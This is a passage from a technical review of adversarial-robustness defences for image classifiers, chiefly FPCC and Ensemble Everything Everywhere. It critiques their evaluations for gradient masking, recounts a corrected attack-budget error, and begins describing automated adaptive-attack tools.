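| MARGIN | 85.80% | 62.34% | 62.10% | 65.76% | 38.46% |
| SCORE | 87.84% | 63.75% | 63.40% | 66.80% | 38.26% |
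| FPCC | 88.64% | 65.58% | 62.84% | 67.14% | 57.95% |
| Prototype loss | 90.45% | 24.20% | 22.78% | 26.96% | 14.56% |
| Prototype loss and adversarial training | 91.89% | 46.43% | 46.09% | 55.00% | 22.47% |
| MMC | 92.70% | 25.12% | 24.97% | 28.46% | 16.68% |
| MMC and adversarial training | 81.80% | 55.03% | 53.87% | 57.92% | 24.32% |
| PROC | 91.20% | 26.60% | 24.32% | 28.06% | 15.03% |

FPCC had the highest accuracy under l∞ PGD, 1.8 points above SCORE, but was about half a point below SCORE under l∞ AutoPGD. Switching from PGD to AutoPGD lowered FPCC's accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with less than half a point for each of the five adversarially trained networks at the top of the table. Averaging ten gradients left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.72%, as expected for a network with no randomness at test time.

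FPCC had its largest lead under PIM, a black-box attack that perturbs patches of the image. FPCC's accuracy was 57.95%, more than 19 points above the next best network's. A targeted version of the attack gave a similar result, 59.01% compared with 37.29%.

The rows for the older defences need some caution. All four clean accuracies for the prototype loss and MMC, with and without adversarial training, match the original papers' figures for a ResNet-110 and a ResNet-32, so Hu and colleagues may have mixed results from different architectures. The robust accuracies without adversarial training, about 23% and 25%, are also well above the AutoAttack results for published prototype-loss and MMC networks, which were below 1%.

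Hu and colleagues concluded that FPCC surpassed the state of the art, but their comparison left out stronger adversarially trained networks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced a WideResNet-28-10 that has 67.31% on RobustBench and also a higher clean accuracy than FPCC, at 92.44%. The leaderboard's top network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, which dates from 2024, the same year as FPCC.

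### Other networks and CIFAR-100

The second comparison on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-100 results are from a VGG-16. The robust accuracies in this table are for the l∞ budget.

| Training | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10: clean | PGD | AutoPGD | VGG-16, CIFAR-100: clean | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.44% | 51.80% | 51.39% | 47.05% | 30.28% | 23.76% |
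| MARGIN | 83.02% | 59.31% | 59.14% | 53.86% | 34.52% | 33.30% |
| SCORE | 85.96% | 61.63% | 61.37% | 51.39% | 34.22% | 32.00% |
| FPCC | 87.65% | 61.82% | 61.39% | 59.87% | 38.69% | 38.54% |
| MMC | 91.85% | 22.46% | 21.36% | 68.83% | 10.79% | 10.08% |

On the ResNet-50, FPCC and SCORE had nearly the same robust accuracy. Under AutoPGD, they differed by 0.02 percentage points, or two of the 10,000 test images. FPCC's clean accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher.

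FPCC's lead was much clearer on CIFAR-100, where its robust accuracy under AutoPGD was 5.2 points higher than MARGIN's and 6.5 points higher than SCORE's. It also had the highest clean accuracy among the methods in the table with more than 30% robust accuracy under PGD. Hu and colleagues report that its clean accuracy was 4.47 points higher than SCORE's, but the figures in their table differ by 8.48 points.

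The paper also reports common checks for gradient masking. On the WideResNet, FPCC's accuracy was 69.33% under one-step FGSM, 71.98% under a black-box version of PGD and 65.58% under white-box, multi-step PGD, the strongest of the three attacks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image had an average length of 1.77, compared with 0.46 for the undefended network, and the paper concludes from this that the gradients had not vanished.

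### What happens when one part is missing

Hu and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the parts to find out what each contributes. They describe the attack in this experiment as PGD with an l2 budget.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.21% | 0.00% |
| Noise only (SFM) | 92.08% | 0.11% |
| Channel removal only (CFS) | 91.38% | 17.62% |
| Pattern loss only (PRO) | 92.64% | 2.82% |
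| All three (FPCC) | 89.42% | 74.37% |
| FPCC with FGSM examples instead of noise | 82.21% | 46.17% |
| FPCC with Dropout instead of CFS | 87.63% | 3.07% |
| FPCC with centre loss instead of PRO | 90.68% | 21.79% |

The separate gains add up to about 21 points, but the three parts together gave 74. Hu and colleagues explain that an unmodified image's features already keep the correct pattern, so the pattern loss can strengthen them only when noise and missing channels have disturbed them. The experiment does not show how much the noise contributes, because no row combines CFS and PRO without noise.

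The norm behind the 74.37% is also uncertain, because the same figure is labelled l∞ in the paper's comparison of white-box and black-box attacks. If it is an l2 result, the VGG-16 was seven points more robust than the larger WideResNet, which had 67.28% under l2 PGD; the difference was almost nine points if it is an l∞ result.

Training on FGSM examples instead of random noise lowered robust accuracy by 28 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had seen such overfitting with one-step examples at large perturbation budgets. The comparison with noise is still surprising, because Goodfellow and colleagues had found FGSM examples far more useful than noise on MNIST.

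Replacing CFS with Dropout, which differs only in multiplying the remaining features by a constant factor, lowered robustness by 71 points and removed nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern loss constraining the rescaled features instead of the original ones. This explanation is incomplete, because multiplying all the remaining features by the same number doesn't change their pattern. The factor can affect the network in other ways, such as through the constants that later layers add and the size of the features at test time.

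Of these alternatives, the centre loss is the most similar to PRO. It pulls each image's features towards a class centre. Combined with noise and CFS, it gave 21.79%, only about four points more than CFS alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that PRO works better because the relative sizes of the features reflect how a network makes its prediction, while closeness to a centre may not.

### Which layers, and how many channels

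Hu and colleagues also varied the number and position of the pairs of CFS and PRO in the VGG-16. When they added pairs from the first layers towards the last, robust accuracy began to rise steadily only after the seventh pair. When they started from the last layers, accuracy rose from the first pair, then tended to fall as they added pairs to the early layers. They concluded that the constraint works best in the deeper layers. Mustafa and colleagues had similarly found that the prototype loss gave no protection when they applied it only to the first layer.

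Another experiment varied the share of channels that CFS keeps. Lowering it from 100% to 80% raised robust accuracy to its peak and slightly reduced clean accuracy. Below 50%, both accuracies fell sharply, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of keeping the correct pattern with so few channels. For example, with half the channels missing, three particular channels would all be kept in only one training pass in eight.

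Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have experimental evidence for FPCC but no theory. They also acknowledge that recent purification methods have higher robust accuracy than FPCC, although those methods leave the classifier itself as vulnerable as before and add computation to every prediction.

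## What the tests of FPCC establish, and the attack that has yet to be run

Earlier defences in this family that trained without adversarial examples lost nearly all their robustness once other researchers attacked them. Hu and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for FPCC than those defences had, 62.84% under AutoPGD on a WideResNet-28-10, but nobody appears to have published an independent test.

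### Three checks for masked gradients

Hu and colleagues used three checks to argue that FPCC does not mask gradients. In one, PGD lowered the WideResNet's accuracy to 65.58%, while one-step FGSM lowered it only to 69.33%. This rules out a PGD attack that stops making progress after its first step. However, two defences that AutoAttack had already broken, MMC and the prototype loss, pass the same check by a wider margin. MMC had 44.70% accuracy under FGSM and 25.12% under PGD, and the prototype loss had 43.65% and 24.20%.

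The black-box version of PGD left FPCC with 71.98% accuracy, more than the white-box version did, and left the undefended WideResNet with 0.03%. FPCC therefore resists perturbations that fool an ordinary network. This result is modest, since the prototype-loss network kept 76.4% accuracy against perturbations transferred from an undefended network. Hu and colleagues do not name the substitute network they used. Carlini and colleagues recommend one as similar as possible to the defended network, which here would be a second network trained with FPCC.

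The results of the patch attack PIM seem to contradict this check, because PIM is a black-box attack and lowered FPCC's accuracy to 57.95%, further than either PGD or AutoPGD did. That would normally be a strong sign of masked gradients, but PIM probably had a larger budget. It also lowered standard adversarial training to 19.36%, while AutoAttack left a published adversarially trained network with almost the same clean accuracy at 44.04%. A black-box attack is unlikely to beat all of AutoAttack by 25 points within the same budget. If PIM's budget was larger, its results are not evidence of masking, and FPCC's 19-point lead under PIM is only weak evidence of how it would do at the usual budget of 8/255.

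The remaining check measured the average length of the gradient with respect to the image, which was 1.77 for FPCC and 0.46 for the undefended network. FPCC's gradient therefore does not vanish on every image, but it could still vanish on most of them. FPCC misclassifies 11.36% of clean test images, and if the gradient had a length of 15.6 on these and zero on all the others, the average would still be 1.77. Croce and Hein used a more informative version of the check on another defence, counting the gradient entries that were exactly zero and including only correctly classified images. Even a long gradient may point in a direction that does not help the attacker.

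### The same attacks on two broken defences

Carlini and colleagues advise testing a new attack first on defences known to be broken. If the attack fails there, its failure on a new defence means little. The FPCC experiments include such a test, because Hu and colleagues ran the same attacks on MMC and the prototype loss.

The table compares their l∞ results for the WideResNet-28-10 with AutoAttack results for published networks. The SCORE figure in the last column comes from SCORE's designers, and the others come from Croce and Hein.

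| Training | PGD | AutoPGD | AutoAttack, published network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss | 24.20% | 22.78% | 0.28% |
| MMC | 25.12% | 24.97% | 0.00% |
| MMC and adversarial training | 55.03% | 53.87% | 43.48% |
| Standard adversarial training | 50.71% | 50.31% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 50.71% | 50.30% | 53.08% |
| SCORE | 63.75% | 63.40% | 61.51% |
| FPCC | 65.58% | 62.84% | no result |

The two sets of results use different weights and often different architectures, so the individual gaps are only rough. TRADES even had higher accuracy under AutoAttack. But the gap is large for the two defences without adversarial training, which still classified almost a quarter of the test images correctly under the other attacks and practically none under AutoAttack. These two rows are the most relevant to FPCC, which also trains without adversarial examples.

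The table's AutoPGD figure for MMC, 24.97%, is odd in another way. Croce and Hein ran the same search on a published MMC network and measured 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.49% with the untargeted DLR loss. The table's figure is far from both, but close to the 24.8% that MMC's designers originally reported under their own PGD attack. The simplest explanation is that Hu and colleagues used attacks about as strong as those in the original papers, which had missed nearly all the adversarial examples. The networks they tested may also have behaved differently from the published ones.

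Carlini and colleagues say that a comparison should give the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each older defence. For MMC and the prototype loss, these figures had been public for four years when the FPCC paper appeared. Listing them would have made FPCC's lead over earlier clean training look larger, but it would also have shown readers how badly such defences had done under stronger attacks.

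The comparison shows only that these attacks can give a network with no robustness a score of about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from FPCC's score would not give its true robustness, because the error depends on how a defence interferes with an attack and can be much smaller or much larger. Among the other networks that Croce and Hein tested, one for CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and one for MNIST fell from 64.25% to 0.00%, so a high reported score does not guarantee that a network has any robustness.

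### Several attacks that are nearly one

None of the attacks was designed for FPCC or used its learned class patterns, although Hu and colleagues describe PGD and AutoPGD as adaptive attacks. AutoPGD does adapt its step size as it runs.

The evaluation was also less varied than the number of attacks suggests. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. FPCC had 65.97% accuracy under BIM and 66.49% under MIM, both within a percentage point of its result under PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against such repetition because a fault that stops one of these attacks will probably stop them all.

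Averaging ten gradients adds nothing either, because the trained network is deterministic. Hu and colleagues included it because FPCC's training involves randomness. Yet some results changed considerably between the two attacks. On the ResNet-50, FPCC's accuracy under the l2 attack fell from 66.92% to 65.23%, moving it from slightly ahead of SCORE to slightly behind. For the prototype loss with adversarial training on the WideResNet, accuracy rose from 55.13% to 61.14%. Averaging cannot have caused these changes, so some other setting must have differed between the attacks. Leads of less than two points in these tables are therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

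AutoPGD is the most useful of the attacks, and its results are mixed. On the WideResNet, FPCC lost 2.7 points when the attack was switched from PGD to AutoPGD, while the five adversarially trained comparison models each lost less than half a point. This suggests that PGD had missed perturbations on FPCC in particular. On the ResNet-50, however, FPCC's loss of 0.43 points was within the comparison models' range of 0.09 to 0.50. On CIFAR-100, FPCC lost only 0.15 points, while standard adversarial training lost 6.52 and TRADES lost 9.35. FPCC's drop was unusually large in only one of the three comparisons, which is a reason to test further but weak evidence of masking.

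AutoPGD is also only one part of AutoAttack, and its strength depends on the loss, which Hu and colleagues do not specify. In Croce and Hein's study of 49 networks, AutoPGD with cross-entropy lowered the published robust accuracy in 21 cases, while the targeted version with the DLR loss lowered it in 45. The full AutoAttack can lower measured accuracy by many percentage points even when a network has real robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a fast form of adversarial training and measured 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

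### A constant factor that removes the robustness

The highest robust accuracy reported for FPCC is 74.37%, on a VGG-16. The paper labels this result inconsistently, as both l∞ and l2, but it would be remarkable under either norm. If it is an l∞ result at 8/255, it would exceed the 73.71% achieved by the network that led RobustBench in April 2026. If it is an l2 result, it would exceed the 72.91% achieved by the best of the five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at that budget. However, those two networks were tested with AutoAttack, while FPCC was tested only with PGD.

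The same VGG-16's accuracy fell to 3.07% when Dropout replaced FPCC's own channel removal. The two methods differ only in that Dropout also multiplies the remaining channels by a constant, so the drop is hard to reconcile with genuine robustness.

One possible explanation is that the missing constant makes the logits very large at test time. If training removes a fifth of the channels at each of several positions, and no layer in between undoes the resulting 1.25-fold increase, the factors multiply. Five positions would give a factor of about 3, and ten would give about 9.3.

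A factor of 9.3 would turn logits of 10, 6, 2 and 0 into 93, 56, 19 and 0. A computer using 32-bit numbers would then round the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy would nearly vanish. But on misclassified images, larger logits lengthen the gradient, which could help explain why FPCC's gradients are longer on average than the undefended network's.

This explanation is only a hypothesis. If AutoPGD used the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, the AutoPGD results are already evidence against it. Dividing the logits by 10 or 100 before the attack would test it directly. If accuracy under PGD stayed the same, vanishing gradients of this kind would be unlikely to explain the difference between FPCC and Dropout.

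### Noise, patterns and the worst case

The argument behind FPCC has a gap that better experiments could close but a correct pattern on ordinary images cannot. Suppose that an image always gets the right label when its pattern p lies within some distance r of its class pattern d_y. Robustness then requires

max over δ within the budget of ‖p(x + δ) − d_y‖₁ < r.

Training instead lowers the average of this distance over random noise and randomly missing channels. The average can be tiny even when the maximum is large. In the linear example at the beginning, the worst perturbation changed the score 96 times as much as typical noise of the same size. If a pattern behaved like that score and noise typically moved it by 0.05, an attack of the same size could move it by 4.8. For ten logits, a distance of 3.33 can be enough to change the label.

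Ordinary networks also have class-typical features on clean images. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) followed images through the layers of a ResNet-20 that had no special defence. The features of clean images became steadily more similar to the centre of their class, while those of adversarial examples moved away from it. A simple threshold on this similarity detected 80.28% of the adversarial examples. A network can therefore have class-typical features on clean images and still lose them under attack, so the distances for attacked images matter most for FPCC's argument.

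None of this proves that FPCC fails. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem about clean training does not cover a loss on the latent features, and randomly removing channels might force a network to rely on evidence that is harder to disturb. If it does, the protection should survive an attack on the patterns themselves.

### An attack built for FPCC

An adequate test would start with the published MMC and prototype-loss networks. Unless it reduces both to nearly zero, it is too weak to say much about FPCC. It would then apply several different kinds of attack to the FPCC network:

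- The full AutoAttack, at the usual budgets for both norms.
- Targeted attacks on each of the nine wrong classes, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Carlini and colleagues found that attacks at this budget usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255, and that at least ten random starting points are effective.
- Attacks that try to give the image another class's pattern in the constrained layers.
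- Black-box attacks, including one that sees only the predicted label and so does not depend on the logits at all. Perturbations transferred from the variant with Dropout would also be useful, because that network is almost identical to FPCC and PGD finds its adversarial examples easily.
- Larger and larger budgets, until accuracy reaches zero.

An image should count as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. The FPCC paper reports a separate accuracy for each attack, which may not show when different attacks fool the model on different images.

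The attack on the patterns is the one designed specifically for this defence. For a wrong class t, it searches within the budget for the perturbation that minimises

Σ_l ‖p⁽ˡ⁾(x + δ) − d⁽ˡ⁾_t‖², summed over the constrained layers l.

Training produces the target patterns d_t. If the defender deletes them afterwards, the attacker can estimate them from the patterns of ordinary images of class t. FPCC uses the sum of absolute differences, but squared differences are probably easier to minimise because they give the most weight to the entries furthest from the target. As with MMC, the attacker should try all nine wrong classes.

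An attack that matches another class's pattern may not change the label, because the pattern leaves out the overall size of the features and their positions in the image. A stronger version would add the gap between the logits of the target class and the correct class to the objective. Alternatively, the attacker could imitate all the features of a real image from the target class.

For each image, the test should record the final label and the distance from the image's pattern to each class's pattern. If the label changes while the image's pattern stays close to that of the correct class, the pattern does not determine the prediction in the way Hu and colleagues assume. If the pattern moves to that of another class, the assumption may be correct, but training has not prevented the attack from changing the pattern.

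### How to read the result

The strongest support for FPCC would be a WideResNet-28-10 that kept about 60% accuracy against all these attacks combined. Its accuracy should also fall steadily to zero as the budget grows, and black-box attacks should find few adversarial examples that the white-box attacks miss. FPCC would then roughly match SCORE, which trains on adversarial examples, without using any itself. No earlier defence in this family had managed that.

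A result near zero would refute the claim of robustness for that network, as it did for MMC. A result of 20% to 40% would refute the claim to surpass the state of the art, because even standard adversarial training does better, but it would also show that clean training with a feature constraint can provide some protection. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that the ideas behind the thirteen defences they circumvented may still have some merit, even though the original evaluations greatly overstated it.

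The test could tell these outcomes apart with fewer than the full 10,000 test images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 images per network. The sampling error with 1,024 images is about 1.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 30% but too large to rank FPCC against SCORE.

### No public network to attack

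The conference page for the paper by Hu and colleagues doesn't link to code, trained weights or the supplementary material, which specifies the layers that FPCC constrains. None of these seems to be available elsewhere. A search found no independent re-test of FPCC and no later paper that uses it as a baseline, though it may have missed some. This lack of outside testing doesn't show that FPCC is broken.

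This situation is common. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one set out to re-test existing ones. They also report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences they studied as attacking them. Tramèr and colleagues had an easier start, because the code for all thirteen defences they studied was public or available on request.

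Without the original weights, a tester would have to retrain FPCC and choose which layers to constrain and how heavily to weight the pattern loss. If the retrained network then failed, FPCC's designers could reasonably blame those choices. The tester could partly guard against this by matching the published results, because a WideResNet-28-10 that reached about 88.6% clean accuracy and 65.6% under PGD would be close enough to the original for stronger attacks on it to be informative.

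## Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024): agreement among intermediate layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attaches a small classifier to each intermediate layer and combines the predictions, so that an attacker has to mislead several layers at once. Unlike FPCC, it doesn't train hidden layers to keep a fixed pattern for each class. The basic version trains without adversarial examples, yet its reported robustness was close to the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

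### Four noisy copies of each image

The network first turns an image into a stack of four versions. For CIFAR images, these have resolutions of 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, and are then scaled to the same size. Each version gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels in each direction, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Each version has three colour channels, so the network receives 12 channels instead of three. The idea comes from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and so sees an object in many slightly different ways.

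Fort and Lakshminarayanan mostly used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its first and last layers to fit the new input and classes, then trained the whole network on CIFAR images for a few epochs. The learning rate had to be small, because higher rates still gave good clean accuracy but much less robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

### Attacks on one layer at a time

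The second part of the defence uses the predictions of linear probes as votes. Each probe is a single linear layer that predicts the class from the features of one hidden layer, while the rest of the network stays fixed. *LAFEAT* trains similar classifiers to help an attacker.

The reasoning is that an attack on the final layer does not fully carry over to the earlier ones. To test this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The probes on most layers lost little accuracy, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last layers. An image of a dog that the network labelled as a car still had mostly dog-like features in earlier layers.

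Ensemble Everything Everywhere then attacked individual probes. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but the effects were mostly local. Attacks on early layers did not fool middle or late ones, and attacks on middle or late layers were similarly limited.

These results differ from those of *LAFEAT*, where perturbations aimed at an inner block often changed the final label, possibly because the networks were different. More importantly, each attack here targeted one layer, whereas an attacker who knows the defence would raise the loss of many probes at once. The experiment shows that such an attack is harder, but not that it is impossible within the perturbation budget.

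### How CrossMax combines the predictions

Averaging the logits of all the probes would let one badly misled layer outvote the rest. CrossMax, the rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed to prevent this, has three steps:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's largest logit. Its favourite class then has a score of 0 and all the others are negative.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives to that class.
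3. For each class, take the median of the layers' scores, or the k-th highest. The class with the largest result wins.

For the probes of a single network, k is usually 3. The inspiration is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an extreme bid does not set the price.

Suppose three layers classify a photograph of a cat, and an attack has made layer C classify the photograph as a truck with near certainty. Each cell lists the numbers for cat, dog and truck, in that order.

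| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, 0, −5 |
| B | 6, 3, 2 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
| C | 2, 4, 20 | −18, −16, 0 | −18, −14, 0 |
| Combined | mean: 4.3, 3.3, 7.3 | | median: 0, −1, −4 |

The mean gives the label "truck", while CrossMax gives "cat". Raising layer C's truck logit from 20 to 200 would not change the CrossMax result.

The rule also has a strange property. If a_c is the score for class c after step 1, the final score is

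score_c = (k-th highest a_c among the layers) − (highest a_c among the layers).

This measures how closely the leading layers' scores for a class match, not how high those scores are. If every layer gave "dog" a score of −6 after step 1, its final score would be 0, the highest possible. The rule presumably works on ordinary images because several layers rank the correct class first and so give it exactly the same score after step 1, whereas their scores for the other classes vary.

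Robust accuracy depends heavily on the two subtractions and their order. In an ensemble of ten separate ResNet-18 networks attacked at 4/255, it was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 4% with only the first or neither, and 0% with only the second or with the order reversed.

### The reported results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the final tests with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, at a budget of 8/255. The table shows the ResNet-152 results. A self-ensemble uses CrossMax to combine the probes of one network, and the largest model combines self-ensembles from three training runs.

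| Model | CIFAR-10: clean | Under attack | CIFAR-100: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-resolution input only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| Input only, with adversarial training | 87.19% | 46.88% | 62.72% | 37.50% |
| Self-ensemble, with adversarial training | 84.58% | 67.94% | 58.93% | 47.85% |
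| Three self-ensembles, with adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

The best networks on the leaderboard at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The largest model therefore appeared to beat the CIFAR-100 record without adversarial training, and both records after light adversarial training of a few epochs on one-step FGSM examples. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 scored 64.06%, so the apparent robustness did not depend on ImageNet pretraining.

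The CIFAR-10 figures for the ResNet-152 come from only 128 test images. At an accuracy of 78.13%, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the 4.4-point lead over the leaderboard could easily be due to chance.

The evaluation method also raised the reported accuracy, which is measured by running the attacked images through the network again. New random noise in that run can lead the network to classify correctly an image it had misclassified during the attack. For the three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, accuracy was 37.32% after the two attacks but 48.16% in the final run. This method is defensible for a random classifier, because an attacker cannot choose the noise. However, the leaderboard's best networks are deterministic, so running them again on the same images gives the same results.

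Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for gradient masking by replacing the choice of the second-highest score with a plain average in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 self-ensemble. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they reasoned that masking would have caused a much larger drop. But this version kept the random input and both subtractions, either of which could still hinder an attack.

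### Perturbations that look like the target class

The appearance of attacks on the network was also evidence for the defence. An attack on an ordinary network usually adds what looks like noise, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their four-resolution network with a large budget of 128/255, the changes made sense to a person. To turn a pear into an apple, the attack drew an edge that divided the fruit into two apples. It turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain, and made an elephant green and spiky to produce a dinosaur. They could also start from a plain grey image and produce recognisable examples of CIFAR-100 classes in 400 gradient steps.

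Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a network is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The intuition is that if an attacker can only make the network classify an image as an apple by drawing an apple in it, no invisible change will work.

### What the vote conceals from an attacker

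In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. They found that its randomness and its method of combining predictions both caused severe gradient masking.

The input is random enough to make a single gradient unreliable. The lower of the two noise levels in the original paper has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about 25 brightness steps, or three times the attacker's whole budget. Each of the four copies can also be shifted to any of 49 positions, which alone gives almost six million combinations.

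CrossMax can also give a zero gradient for a change that would help the attacker, as the cat example shows. The truck score of −4 comes from layer B, so its gradient with respect to layer A's logits is zero, although raising A's truck logit from 0 to 1.5 would improve the score to −3.5. The gradient with respect to layer C's logits is also zero, because "truck" is already C's top class. An attacker who follows the gradient works on one layer until another replaces it in the ranking, when the gradient abruptly changes direction. This makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described the changing target as a strength of the rule.

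An attacker can use standard methods for both problems, handling the randomness with EOT and the vote with BPDA, which computes the gradient through a smoother rule such as the average of all the probes' logits. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues needed only standard adaptive-attack techniques, and the first version of their paper reported that robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### An error in the attack, and the corrected result

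Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the first attack contained a serious mistake. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but the next round treated the already perturbed image as the original and allowed another 8/255. When Fort reran the code, the total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could be as large as 160/255, which no classifier could withstand.

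Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the total perturbation. Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. Comparing each final image with its original would have exposed the mistake.

The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* appeared in February 2025. It acknowledges Fort and lists additional authors, including Croce and Hein. With the budget properly enforced, the attack was weaker but still very damaging.

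| Dataset | Earlier robust accuracy | After the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

A classifier that gives every image the same label has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the defence's 11% is little evidence of robustness. Such a classifier would score only 1% on CIFAR-100, so the 14% that remains there may include some real robustness. Both figures are far below what adversarial training achieves.

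Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues tested the ResNet-152 self-ensemble from the public code, which was not adversarially trained. They could not test the larger or adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them, so the claims of 78% and 51% remain untested. An adversarially trained version would probably keep the robustness it gained from that training, but nobody has measured how much the vote adds.

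Fort accepts that the defence has some vulnerability but maintains that its robustness is "non-trivial". As evidence, Fort built a stronger self-ensemble from all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, attacked it within the correct budget, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than 14% but less than half the accuracy originally reported for the self-ensemble, so the two sides disagree much less about the outcome than their dispute over the code suggests.

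Jabary's master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025), separately supports the negative result. Jabary experimented with the published code and found the approach promising, but concluded that robustness without adversarial training remained out of reach.

### Why meaningful-looking attacks are weak evidence

The network whose attacks looked meaningful lost most of its robust accuracy, a direct counterexample to the proposed hypothesis. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues also cite as a precedent ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020.

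A comparison in the original paper also suggests that a network whose generated images look more human is not necessarily more robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated images from the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, and found only suggestive patterns where their own network had produced recognisable objects. But the adversarially trained network has 42.67% robust accuracy, three times that of their defence under the corrected attack.

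Other experiments in the paper suggest that the meaningful shapes may come from the search method, which can produce them even from a network that is easy to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked standard, undefended ImageNet classifiers, building the perturbation as a sum of components at many resolutions and adding random shifts and noise during the search. The results were again recognisable objects. Against CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a plain full-resolution attack produced a noise-like pattern, and structure emerged as they added random noise, shifts and extra resolutions.

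The defence builds the same operations into the network, so every gradient passes through them. The 4 × 4 copy, for example, averages the image over blocks of roughly 8 × 8 pixels, so its gradient tends to change whole blocks together and produce broad shapes. An attack that follows this gradient finds one way to fool the network, but perturbations with no recognisable shape may also fool it. Robust accuracy depends on whether any perturbation that fools the network stays within 8/255.

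Fort, however, argues that some successful attacks within the budget should not count as failures of the network, because they also seem to change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw attacked images of a house and the sea and chose from a short list of classes. Most chose "road" for the house and "mountain" for the sea, as the network had.

If this were common, the usual benchmarks would underestimate robustness. But two images and a short list of answers are very little evidence, especially since CIFAR photographs are so small that people may misread them even without an attack. A proper test would be to show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the originals and count how often the perturbation changed their answer.

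## AI agents that write the attacks: AutoAdvExBench and after (2025 to 2026)

Writing an adaptive attack is a lot of work for an expert, who has to get the defence running, find out why standard attacks fail on it, and write a stronger attack. Few people do this for image classifiers, and research has been moving away from them towards large language models, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Many defences, including FPCC, therefore never get an outside test. Software that could write adaptive attacks would remove much of this work.

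In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. But their attacks on thirteen defences used only known techniques. They mostly chose and combined these techniques, and a computer can search through combinations, so automation was still worth trying.

### Searching through known components

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, presented a tool that does this, Adaptive AutoAttack. It chooses three things for each defence:

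- An attack algorithm and its settings. There are eight algorithms, including PGD and the searches used in AutoAttack, and the settings include the number of steps and restarts.
- A modified copy of the network for computing gradients. The tool can remove a layer if its input and output have the same size, or use BPDA to approximate its gradient. It always checks the resulting images on the original network.
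- A loss. There are five formulas, most of which the tool can use with or without a target class, and on logits or probabilities.

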